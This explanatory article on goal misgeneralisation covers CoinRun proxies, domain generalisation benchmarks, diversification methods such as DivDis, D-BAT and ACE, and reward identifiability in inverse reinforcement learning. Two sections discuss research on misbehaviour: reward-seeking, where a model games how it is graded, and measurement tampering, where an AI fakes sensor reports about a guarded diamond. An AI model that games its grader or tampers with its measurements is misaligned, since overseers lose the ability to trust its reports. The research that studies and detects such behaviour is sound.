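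More training on the same data does not help, because the ratio of the weights stays the same and the updates shrink towards zero as the classifier becomes confident. Features in a deep network have no fixed size, but those the network can easily compute from the pixels have a similar advantage. For example, a printed mark in the corner of an X-ray is probably easier to detect than a faint shadow on a lung.

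### Worst groups and invariant predictors

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues applied to neural networks, divides the training data into groups and minimises the loss on the worst one:

min_f max_g R_g(f),

where R_g(f) is the average loss of predictor f on group g. Imagine that 95% of the X-rays show either sick patients at hospital A or healthy patients at hospital B. A classifier that recognises the hospital makes errors on only 5% of all images, but it gets every image wrong in the two rare groups, healthy patients at A and sick patients at B. A second classifier looks at the lungs and makes errors on 10% of the images in every group. Plain training, which minimises the average loss over all the data, prefers the first classifier. Group DRO prefers the second, because its worst group has an error rate of 10% instead of 100%.

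To form these groups, someone must have recorded the hospital and suspected that it might mislead the network. Some later methods avoid the need for group labels by giving more weight to examples that a first network got wrong, but they still need images from the rare groups. If hospital A had treated only sick patients and B only healthy ones, the hospital classifier would have no errors in either remaining group, and group DRO would favor it too. Very large networks are also a problem because they can fit every training image, which brings every group's loss close to zero. Group DRO then has little loss left to reduce unless the designer limits the fit.

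Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, does not require anyone to name the spurious feature. It uses data from several training environments, such as different hospitals, and splits the network in two. A representation Φ turns each input into features, and a final layer w turns those features into a prediction. Training minimises the total loss

Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ),

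on condition that w is the best possible final layer for Φ in every environment e. Deep networks can satisfy this condition only approximately, so practical versions add a penalty for departing from it.

In a common test, a network has to sort coloured handwritten digits into low and high. Suppose some labels are wrong, so that a digit's shape agrees with its label 75% of the time in every training environment. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Plain training would rely heavily on colour, which is right 85% of the time on average. But a final layer that uses colour should be 80% confident in the first environment and 90% confident in the second, so no single layer is best in both. A layer that uses shape should be 75% confident in both, so shape meets the condition. If colour later agrees with the label only 10% of the time, a network that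 uses only shape will still be right 75% of the time.

IRM can exclude colour here only because colour was more reliable in one environment than in the other. Langosco and colleagues suggest that invariant predictors might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward. But in the original CoinRun, going right earns the full reward on every training level. No matter how a designer divided those levels into environments, "go right" would be as invariant as "get the coin".

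### Plain training is hard to beat

Methods like these belong to domain generalisation, which studies how to train a network on data from several sources so that it performs well on data from a new one. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz built a benchmark called DomainBed to compare these methods fairly. One of its datasets, PACS, contains images of seven kinds of object in four styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches). A network trains on three styles and is tested on the fourth. According to *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026), every method gets the same budget for tuning, and researchers choose among the trained networks using only data from the training styles. Choosing with labelled examples of the fourth style would require information that a developer facing a new setting does not have.

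Under these conditions, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that the special methods hardly beat plain training. DomainBed grew to cover 14 algorithms and seven datasets, and according to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), it showed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. The same review notes that even methods that did well on synthetic tests still had large performance gaps on WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets that includes satellite images and tissue samples.

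Recent comparisons have not rescued IRM, though some newer methods do better. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports these accuracies on PACS, where each column gives the style that the network had not seen:

| Method | Photo | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 95.9% | 86.2% | 76.0% | 77.1% | 83.8% |
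| IRM | 95.8% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 71.1% | 81.1% |
| Fishr | 97.7% | 87.4% | 78.4% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| SAGM | 96.4% | 87.5% | 80.7% | 81.0% | 86.4% |
| GMoE | 98.9% | 89.9% | 83.7% | 76.7% | 87.3% |

GMoE has the best average but does slightly worse than plain training on sketches. It also changes the network's architecture, so its lead may not come from a better training objective. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reduced this ambiguity by freezing the network's pretrained layers. Plain training and IRM then both scored 62.2% on PACS and differed by less than half a point on two other datasets. The paper reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points for its own method. Plain training scored 21.6 points lower on PACS in this set-up than in the table, a far larger difference than any between the methods, so the choice of network and how much of it to train probably matter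 more than the objective.

Researchers are still studying how to choose among trained networks. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) used 540 training runs to study which saved version of a network to keep. Averages can also hide the failures that matter most. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents a method that beats plain training on the DomainBed average, but warns that comparing averages alone can mislead. The method minimises the loss at a chosen quantile of the domains, so a designer can decide how rare a bad domain must be before training can leave it out.

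These benchmarks are only indirect evidence about goals. A network that fails on sketches may be bad at recognising sketched dogs without having learned a different concept of "dog". But the benchmarks do show that a designer can't assume a general-purpose robustness method will bring large gains.

### Moving the coin

In reinforcement learning, designers can often change the training environment. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents that differed only in how often the coin's position was randomised in the training levels. They tested every agent on levels with randomly placed coins and counted the runs in which it missed the coin but reached the end. Randomising the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure, and more randomisation reduced it further.

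An agent that ignores the coin may still run into it. In tests by Armstrong and colleagues, a baseline agent that always went right collected 55.5% of the coins. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often such accidents happen by making the coin invisible. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed a visible coin somewhat less often than an invisible one, so they had not ignored it completely.

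*Goal Misgeneralization* found that the training levels need not cover every coin position. Agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in it.

The same remedy was less effective in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner anyway. They trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within regions of different sizes around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A designer therefore can't assume the 2% from CoinRun will hold for other tasks.

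In another of their environments, Keys and Chests, the proxy (collecting keys) was a step towards the intended goal (opening chests). The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that gathered every key it could find did well. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory display. Preventing this failure would have required varying the ratio of keys to chests during training, which is less obvious than varying the position of a coin.

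Langosco and colleagues also found that a single CoinRun agent could contain two different proxies. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases. So even if a critic learns the intended reward, the actor may not pursue it.

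### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few informative levels may not be enough. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly on it by the intended reward. If a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and total rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average. Real training stops at a policy whose average reward is within some small ε of the best, so if α ≤ ε, it could produce the proxy policy. If distinguishing levels then make up a share β of the levels in deployment, and the proxy policy loses more than C on each, its average reward will be more than βC below the optimum.

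Their alternative is to minimise regret in the worst case. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the reward it forgoes compared with the best policy for that level:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected total reward. An adversary, which is a second algorithm, selects the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps presenting such levels until the agent learns to go to the cheese. In theory, a policy within ε of the minimax solution is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of the available levels. The proof relies on the policy observing the whole level, which means that some policy has zero regret everywhere.

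Minimising regret differs from maximising the worst-case reward, which is closer to group DRO. If walls completely enclose the cheese, every policy gets zero reward, so an adversary that selects levels for low reward could present that level forever. An adversary that selects levels for high regret would not select it, because regret on that level is also zero.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small gridworlds, two with cheese and one with keys and chests. When training levels came from a fixed random distribution, agents needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing to learn the intended goal in two of the gridworlds, and about 1% in the third. Regret-based methods generally needed fewer. The most advanced one edits earlier levels to make similar new ones. When given the exact highest possible reward for each level, it was robust at every positive share tested, down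 to one distinguishing level in 100,000.

Exact regret is rarely available, and the results were less reliable when regret was estimated. The practical estimator used the highest reward the agent had earned on a level in place of the best possible reward. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely earned a high reward by chance on levels with few chests, so the regret estimates were too low. The editing method then did worse than plain randomisation.

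Most of the experiments used edits that could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could, the method could prevent misgeneralisation even if the original training levels included no distinguishing ones. This worked because the editor could move the cheese and the reward function still gave the right score afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that training must be possible on distinguishing levels and that the reward must be reliable there.

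The second condition is a serious obstacle for rewards learned from people. Suppose a reward model has seen only levels with the coin at the far right, and has learned to score progress to the right. Moving the coin would not correct the reward model. An agent that stopped for a coin halfway along would have high regret under this learned reward, and the adversary would pick more such levels until the agent learned to run past the coin and pursue the proxy goal that the method was designed to remove.

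### Does variety favour reward-seeking?

Varied training may also strengthen a different kind of goal, reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how the training process will grade its output and acts to get a high grade. The post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A toy model in the post shows how this could happen. Let p be the probability that a model engages in reward-seeking on a task, s its expected reward when it does, and ℓ its expected reward when it relies on skills local to that task. Its expected reward is

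ps + (1 − p)ℓ.

The pressure on the log-odds of reward-seeking is the derivative of this expression, p(1 − p)(s − ℓ). If p starts at one in 1,000, the pressure is about a thousandth of s − ℓ. In a single environment, the local skill may improve enough to close the gap between ℓ and s before p grows much. With many environments, each local skill still improves mainly through practice on its own task, but reward-seeking gains from practice on all of them, provided it transfers. In the model, the lower the initial probability of reward-seeking, the more environments are required for it to win.

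The post calls its assumptions strong and unrealistic, and proposes experiments to test them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, has since introduced a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They argue that such measurements give a shared basis for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

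One reader of the post objected that arithmetic also generalises well across environments and isn't reward-seeking. This limits the argument, because variety should help anything that transfers, which could include a disposition to do what users intend. The toy model alone doesn't show whether that disposition or reward-seeking would spread faster. Evidence from language models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more with their grader, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3. Both studies compared stages of training, not degrees of variety.

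Even without the toy model, reward-seeking is a harder proxy to remove than "go right". Moving the coin separates it from the right-hand end of the level, but reaching it is still what training rewards. The intended goal and reward-seeking can lead to different behavior only when the reward is wrong, and in those cases a reward-seeking system gets more reward. Adding such cases without correcting their rewards would make the problem worse.

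### When the features never come apart

On the original CoinRun levels, "get the coin" and "go right" have the same average loss, worst-group loss and regret, and are equally invariant. No objective computed from the rewards on those levels can rank one above the other, so the network's inductive bias determines which goal it learns.

A designer who suspects that the coin's position matters can move it in some training levels. But no hospital in 1900 could have supplied a heart transplant as a training case. An agent that encounters such a case after deployment has an example in which features that occurred together in training occur separately, but the example has no label.

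## Can a system list the rival meanings of its own training data?

An unlabelled case can reveal a conflict between two interpretations of a learned concept, although it cannot settle what the concept should mean. A system could in principle collect such cases, work out which interpretations of its training data conflict on them, and let a person choose between those interpretations.

In *$100/$50 rewards for good references* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong asked whether anyone had built a neural network that could list the rival rewards that fit its training data. The network should produce both "get the coin" and "go right", given only data from ordinary CoinRun levels and no prior knowledge of the game. It could also produce two policies, which researchers could tell apart by putting the coin in the middle of a level.

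Armstrong ruled out two easy answers. A Bayesian program can start with a list of reward functions and discard those that do not fit the data, but someone must first put "get the coin" on the list. Some inverse reinforcement learning methods infer how much a person values each feature on a list, but someone must first list the coin and the right-hand side as features. A designer who could list every relevant feature in advance would have little need for value extrapolation.

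Oliver Daniels, who later worked on the problem with Armstrong, won the prize for the best reference. Daniels suggested a method that trains an ensemble of reward models and asks a person for more feedback when the models disagree, but was unsure whether the ensemble would be diverse enough to include both "get the coin" and "go right".

### Why ordinary ensembles agree

Networks trained from different random starting points tend to rely on the same feature. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, showed this with collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, an item of clothing, and a photographed object or animal. In training, any one of the four pictures was enough to predict the label. They trained 32 networks from different random seeds, and every one relied on the handwritten digit. When they randomised the digit,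 the networks did no better than chance.

Their remedy is to penalise similarity between the networks. The gradient of a classifier's output with respect to its input shows which parts of the input affect the output. For two classifiers g₁ and g₂ and a training example with features h, the penalty is

δ(h) = ∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h),

where each gradient is for the classifier's top-scoring class. If both classifiers respond to the digit, their gradients point the same way and the penalty is large. If one responds to the digit and the other to the clothing, it is close to zero. Both classifiers still have to fit the labels, so they agree on the training examples, but their predictions diverge further away from them.

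The table gives the accuracy of the best network in each collection when only one of the four pictures predicts the label. The last column gives the accuracy of the same kind of network trained on data where only that picture predicts the label.

| Predictive picture | 32 ordinary networks | 96 networks with the penalty | Trained on that picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
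| House number | 50.0% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| Object or animal | 50.1% | 61.7% | 68.7% |

Teney and colleagues used test labels to pick the best networks, so the results show that the collection contains a network for each picture, but not that a system could identify which network matches which picture. They argue that it is right to build the collection first and choose from it later. The training data provide no basis for choosing one picture over another, so the choice requires extra information, which can be supplied after training. Gains on natural images were smaller. On photographs of activities such as climbing, where the usual surroundings changed between training and testing, the best network improved from 64.9% to 67.1%.

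### Making predictors disagree about new cases

The gradient penalty uses only the training data, but other diversification methods also use unlabelled examples from the new setting. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced one such method, DivDis. The paper's running example is a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which could have learned to recognise either the animal or the background.

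DivDis trains a network with a shared body and several output layers, called heads. Each head fᵢ makes its own prediction ŷᵢ. Training minimises

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. L(fᵢ) is a head's loss on the labelled photographs, so every head has to fit them. I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled photographs. It is zero when knowing one head's prediction gives no help in guessing the other's. The KL term measures how far a head's overall mix of labels on the new data departs from an expected mix p(y). Without it, a head could make itself independent of the others by calling every new animal a cow.

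Rewarding disagreement alone would not guarantee that the heads use different features, because one head could use the same feature as another and reverse its answer on every new photograph. Penalising mutual information between the heads' answers discourages this. If both labels are equally common, two heads share one bit of information whether they always agree or always disagree. An animal head and a background head share none if cows and camels each appear on grass as often as on sand.

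To choose a head, DivDis ranks the new photographs by how much the heads disagree on them. A person labels the top few, such as a photograph of a cow in a desert, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels, but one was enough in a test that joined handwritten digits to pictures of cars and trucks. A person can also choose a head by looking at a heat map of the image regions each one relies on, which requires no labels from the new setting.

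The main test of DivDis used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds against water or land backgrounds. The training set excluded every picture in which the bird and background did not match. DivDis got 82.4% right on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary two-member ensemble got 34.8%, and the DivDis paper's implementation of the gradient penalty got 33.4%. Giving the ordinary ensemble the same selection step, with its extra labels, raised its score only to 36.0%, so the extra labels alone do not explain the result.

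DivDis also did well on a natural shift. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours, the new images come from a hospital absent from the training data. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best rival that used unlabelled images. It was weaker on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces whose training data contain some exceptions to the spurious correlation. Its worst-group accuracy there was 55.0%, while a method that relies on those exceptions reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels and 40.6% when tuned without them.

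Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate predictors one after another, in a method called D-BAT. They train one predictor normally, then train another to fit the same labels while disagreeing with it on unlabelled examples. For two labels, the penalty on each example is

A = −log( p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ),

where pᵢ(y) is the probability that predictor i gives to label y. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the two predictors would disagree if each drew a label at random from its own probabilities.

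D-BAT comes from a worst-case argument. The correct labels for the new data are unknown, but suppose some rule is right on both the training data and the new data. Because that rule fits the training data, the ordinary predictor h₁ can disagree with it on the new data no more than h₁ disagrees with the most different rule that also fits the training data. D-BAT looks for this most different rule, which gives both another interpretation of the labels and an estimate of how wrong h₁ could be.

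In one test, every digit had its own colour in training and a random colour afterwards. An ordinary network got 12.3% right, and the better of D-BAT's two predictors got 90.2%. When Pagliardini and colleagues joined digits to pictures of cars and trucks, D-BAT raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3%, but only to 58.0% if the unlabelled pictures showed other things, such as frogs and cats. They also warn of a new shortcut, in which a predictor uses the original feature and reverses its answer on new images. This can happen if recognising that an image is new is easier than learning another feature.

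### HappyFaces and the mix rate

In 2022 Aligned AI released HappyFaces, a benchmark for finding two interpretations of the same labels. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. The word always matches the expression in the labelled images but conflicts with it in some of the unlabelled ones, and the share of unlabelled images that conflict is called the mix rate. An algorithm has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word, without being told which unlabelled images conflict.

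The test images contain all four combinations in equal numbers, and the score averages the accuracy of the two classifiers. If both classifiers read only the word, they score 75%, because one is always right and the other is right half the time. The benchmark records the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90%, and the average score for mix rates from 0% to 30%. Aligned AI's own method scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%, and averaged 90.3% over the range.

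One reader objected that HappyFaces is a clustering problem. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four clusters and use the labelled images to identify two of them. It could then assign the other two to "happy" and "sad" in both ways, which gives the two classifiers. This is a reasonable description of the benchmark, but the number of clusters doubles with each additional yes-or-no feature.

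Aligned AI concentrated on low mix rates because an agent should notice a conflict before it has seen many examples. DivDis has trouble at low mix rates. If both words and both expressions are equally common and 10% of the unlabelled images conflict, a perfect word classifier and a perfect expression classifier agree on 90% of images and share about 0.53 bits of information. DivDis penalises this correct pair, and training can lower the penalty by making the heads disagree about images on which the word and face match. At a mix rate of 50%, the correct pair shares no information, so DivDis doesn't penalise it. D-BAT penalises any agreement on the new data, so its ideal mix rate is 100%.

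Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, describe a method that requires disagreement on only some of the new data. ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, uses a lower bound on the mix rate. Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled images and the bound is 10%. ACE finds the 50 images that the heads are most likely to label 0 and 1 respectively, and the 50 that they are most likely to label 1 and 0. It trains the heads to be more confident in those disagreements and puts no pressure on the other 900 images. For two heads, the loss on the new data is

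(1/k) Σ_{x∈T₀₁} [ℓ(0 | x, f₁) + ℓ(1 | x, f₂)] + (1/k) Σ_{x∈T₁₀} [ℓ(1 | x, f₁) + ℓ(0 | x, f₂)],

where T₀₁ and T₁₀ are the two groups of images, each of size k, and ℓ is the usual classification loss. ACE keeps updating the groups during training, so small initial differences between the heads can grow into separate concepts. The correct pair of concepts achieves the lowest possible loss as long as the bound is no higher than the true mix rate.

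Tests on six datasets, with mix rates from 10% to 100%, mostly matched this analysis. DivDis did best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%. ACE with a 10% bound beat the other methods at a mix rate of 10%, but got worse as conflicts became more common. With a 50% bound, it was best at mix rates of 50% and above and poor below that. So a designer still needs a reasonable estimate of how often the features conflict. Daniels and colleagues try to infer this rate from the loss on held-out data, which rises when the bound is too high. This worked well on artificial datasets and moderately well on realistic ones, but they used information about the true answers to choose the cut-off.

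Armstrong and colleagues had already used ACE to produce both candidate rewards in CoinRun. They knew of no earlier use of diversification in reinforcement learning.

Learning the intended feature is easier when the training data contain a few exceptions to the spurious rule. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) finds these exceptions by applying a fixed perturbation to the inputs of a fully trained network. Images that follow the rule usually keep their predicted label, while the exceptions, which the network has had to fit individually, change label far more often. Using this information to rebalance the training data raised worst-group accuracy on the ordinary Waterbirds data from 57.3% to 80.8%.

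### How many interpretations are there?

HappyFaces asks for two classifiers because people see two relevant features in the images. On AXRP, Armstrong used a simpler example to show how much that number depends on human judgement. Each training image has either a zero above another zero, labelled "zero", or a one above another one, labelled "one". A person sees a top digit and a bottom digit, but a classifier could use any piece of either digit, such as the upper left curve of the top zero, so the images contain hundreds of usable features.

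Unlabelled data determine which of these features are worth separating, as with the two halves of CoinRun's coin. If the new images show a zero above a one or a one above a zero, the algorithm needs to separate the top digit from the bottom one, but not yet the left half of either digit from the right.

Lee and colleagues express the same idea formally. They start with all the predictors that fit the training data, then treat two predictors as equivalent if they give the same label to every unlabelled example. In the double-digit case, if a predictor treats all images of the same type alike, only four rules remain: follow the top digit, follow the bottom digit, answer "one" if both digits are ones, and answer "one" if at least one of them is. If all four types of image are equally common, the top-digit and bottom-digit rules are the only independent pair, so the DivDis penalty favours the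 pair that a person would name.

This result depends on having only two new types of image. If each of n new examples can take either label, there are up to 2ⁿ ways to label them, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred examples.

### What two heads leave to luck

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested how much DivDis and D-BAT depend on their set-up. They assumed a perfect selection step, so a method failed only if none of its predictors had learned the intended feature. Changing how often the features conflicted in the unlabelled data cut accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

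The choice of network also mattered. Switching from the best network to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points on Waterbirds with no exceptions and on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects. With the second-best network, DivDis reached only 49.4% on the worst group in Waterbirds. Good performance on ImageNet did not reliably predict that a network would work well for diversification.

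Which network works best can depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built a task in which the intended labels coincided in training with two spurious rules. A simple fully connected network tended to learn one of these rules, and ResNet-18, a convolutional network, tended to learn the other. They applied D-BAT with two sets of unlabelled images. With one set, the simple network reached 89.2% and ResNet-18 reached 56.7%. With the other, the simple network fell to 55.4% and ResNet-18 rose to 77.0%. Each network did well when the rule it tended to learn always conflicted with the intended labels on the unlabelled data, because a predictor trained to disagree with that rule then had to follow the intended labels.

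Training more predictors did not help in Benoit and colleagues' tests. D-BAT scored 57.1% on Waterbirds with two, three, four or five predictors, and DivDis got worse with as many as 64 heads. Teney and colleagues did get better results with larger collections of predictors, but their collages had four planted features to find, whereas Benoit and colleagues were looking for one intended feature alongside a spurious one.

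Benoit and colleagues also proved that diversity cannot guarantee success. Suppose two new images should both be labelled 1. Three predictors might label them 0 and 0, 0 and 1, and 1 and 0. Every pair disagrees on at least half of the images, yet no predictor gets more than half right. In general, for n new examples with two possible labels, 2n − 1 predictors can be diverse in this sense and no better than chance. Diversification works in practice because networks are more likely to learn some features than others, even when a penalty pushes them apart. If a network did not tend to represent the coin in CoinRun, adding heads might never produce "get the coin".

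### Language models and features in words

Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on small language models in a task called measurement tampering detection. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and sensors report whether the diamond is still there. On trusted examples the sensors are accurate, so "the diamond is safe" and "the sensors report that the diamond is safe" fit the labels equally well. On untrusted examples the AI may have tampered with the sensors, and the task is to distinguish real successes from faked ones.

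Tampering occurs only when the outcome is bad, so the heads need to disagree in just one direction. The head that outputs "no" when they disagree is therefore the one that tracks the outcome. The best existing method, which checks the network's internals for evidence of tampering, had the highest AUROC on both tasks, with 98.5% on the vault task and 96.1% on a task built from generated stories. ACE came within one percentage point of it on the vault task and clearly beat the other baselines on the story task. Unlike the best method, ACE did not use the measurements from untrusted examples, so it might still work against an agent that never leaves traces of failed attempts. The language models had about 350 million and one billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier systems.

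A diversified head comes with no description of what it has learned, and a person may struggle to work it out. *S²COPE* (2026) uses a generator that describes features in words. The researchers applied it to photographs of skin lesions, in which coloured calibration patches tend to appear beside benign lesions. Without any information about the patches, the generator produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker". The researchers then used labels for the patches to choose which described features to filter out, and retrained the classifier. Naming the feature was much easier than removing its influence. Adding a patch to a correctly classified malignant lesion caused an error 74.9% of the time before filtering and 59.9% of the time afterwards.

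A feature can also predict the labels without affecting a classifier's decisions. *UNMASK* (2026) therefore searches text data for features that predict the labels, then runs causal tests to see which ones the trained classifier uses. These tests help explain the classifier's errors. For value extrapolation, the unused features matter too, because one of them may be what the designers meant.

Other researchers try to prevent a language model from generalising wrongly. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compares seven methods that do this using a limited amount of alignment data. Such methods suit cases where designers can already supply examples of the behaviour they want.

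### Is this just underspecification?

One commenter asked Armstrong and Gorman how model splintering differs from underspecification and the Rashomon effect, which is the existence of many different explanations for the same phenomenon. (The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of a crime.) In machine learning, a Rashomon set contains all the predictors that perform almost as well as the best one. Lee and colleagues define a similar set,

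F^ε = {f : L(f) ≤ ε},

which contains every predictor f whose loss L on the training distribution is at most ε. They describe their method as an extension of Rashomon sets to problems with unlabelled data from a new setting.

Underspecification and splintering overlap a lot, since an underspecified reward splinters when the agent meets cases where the candidate rewards disagree. But splintering also includes changes to the features themselves. For example, a Rashomon set built from the factory robot's original features could not have contained a reward for palladium.

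Armstrong and Gorman also want to use the list of candidates to learn what people meant. A person who labels an unfamiliar image for an ordinary classifier provides one more training example. If a system has already learned separate classifiers for facial expressions and written words, a single label for a smiling face marked "SAD" selects which classifier to use for every later image. This makes better use of the person's time, provided one of the candidates is the rule the person has in mind.

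## What survives when a learned reward is moved to a new environment?

After a person picks a candidate reward, or an algorithm infers one from behaviour, the agent still has to use it in a new environment. Transfer learning is the study of how to reuse what a system learned in one task or setting to do better in another. The most familiar example is pretraining a language model on text and then adapting it to particular tasks. In reinforcement learning, an agent can carry over a policy (a skill) or a reward (a goal).

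*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that learned rewards transfer better than learned policies. Even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, can make a policy useless, while the reward still applies. For example, if a road closes, a car that has learned where the driver wanted to go can plan another route, but one that has only copied the driver's turns will run into the barrier.

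Replanning also makes errors in the reward more dangerous. An agent with a slightly wrong reward works out again how to maximise it in the new environment, so an error that made no difference in training can determine what the agent does.

### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

In inverse reinforcement learning, a reward is identifiable if the behaviour of the expert, the person being observed, determines it, apart from changes that never matter, such as adding the same constant everywhere. Usually it is not identifiable, and the main reason is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward R by

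R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

Suppose a warehouse cart waits at a junction with two levers. In training, the left lever sends it to a depot and the right lever sends it to an empty siding. A step in the depot gives a reward of 10, nothing else gives a reward, and then the run ends. With γ = 0.9, pulling left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and pulling right is worth 0. Now let Φ be 9 at the junction, 10 in the depot, and 0 in the siding and after the end. The reward for pulling left becomes 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, the reward in the depot becomes 10 − 10 = 0, and the reward for pulling right becomes −9. The total for each lever has dropped by 9,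 so left is still better by 9.

The trouble starts when an algorithm stores the reward by state and action alone. It then has to replace Φ(s′) by its expected value under the training dynamics T, the probabilities of reaching each next state:

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

For the cart, r̂ is 0 for pulling left, −9 for pulling right, and 0 in the depot and the siding. This reward perfectly explains the training behaviour, before an engineer swaps the tracks.

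| Tracks | Lever | Leads to | True total | Shaped total (R′) | Folded total (r̂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Left | Depot | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Original | Right | Siding | 0 | −9 | −9 |
| Swapped | Left | Siding | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Swapped | Right | Depot | 9 | 0 | −9 |

R′ depends on where the cart actually ends up, so it still rewards reaching the depot. The folded reward r̂ now rewards pulling the lever that the expert pulled, so a cart that maximises it rolls into the siding.

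Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how many rewards fit an expert's behaviour in one environment. They assumed an entropy-regularised expert, who takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. If π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and λ measures how random the expert is, the rewards that fit are exactly

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

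for any function v at all. With 20 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 100 numbers. The expert's action probabilities supply 80 independent ones, which leaves 20 free. The free part has the same form as the folded term in the cart's reward, so even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy can't exclude the cart's mistake.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the ambiguity by restricting the reward. Their method, AIRL, trains two systems against each other. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent learns to be taken for the expert. The discriminator computes

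D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)), with f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where π is the agent's current policy. The function h absorbs the shaping, and g, which sees only the state, is the reward that the agent takes to a new environment. In the cart's case, g has no access to the levers, so it can't learn to reward pulling one of them.

Fu and colleagues proved that if a state-only reward explains the expert in one environment, it is correct under all dynamics, up to a constant. The proof requires that the true reward also depend only on the state and that the dynamics link all states together in a certain sense. The recovery result for AIRL itself also assumes deterministic dynamics.

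In one test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and the researchers moved the wall after learning the reward. Only agents trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The rewards learned by the other methods favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked. In another test, the researchers learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. An agent trained on the AIRL reward turned its body round and crawled with its hind legs, scoring 130.3. An agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5, and a copied policy transferred to the altered ant scored −58.8.

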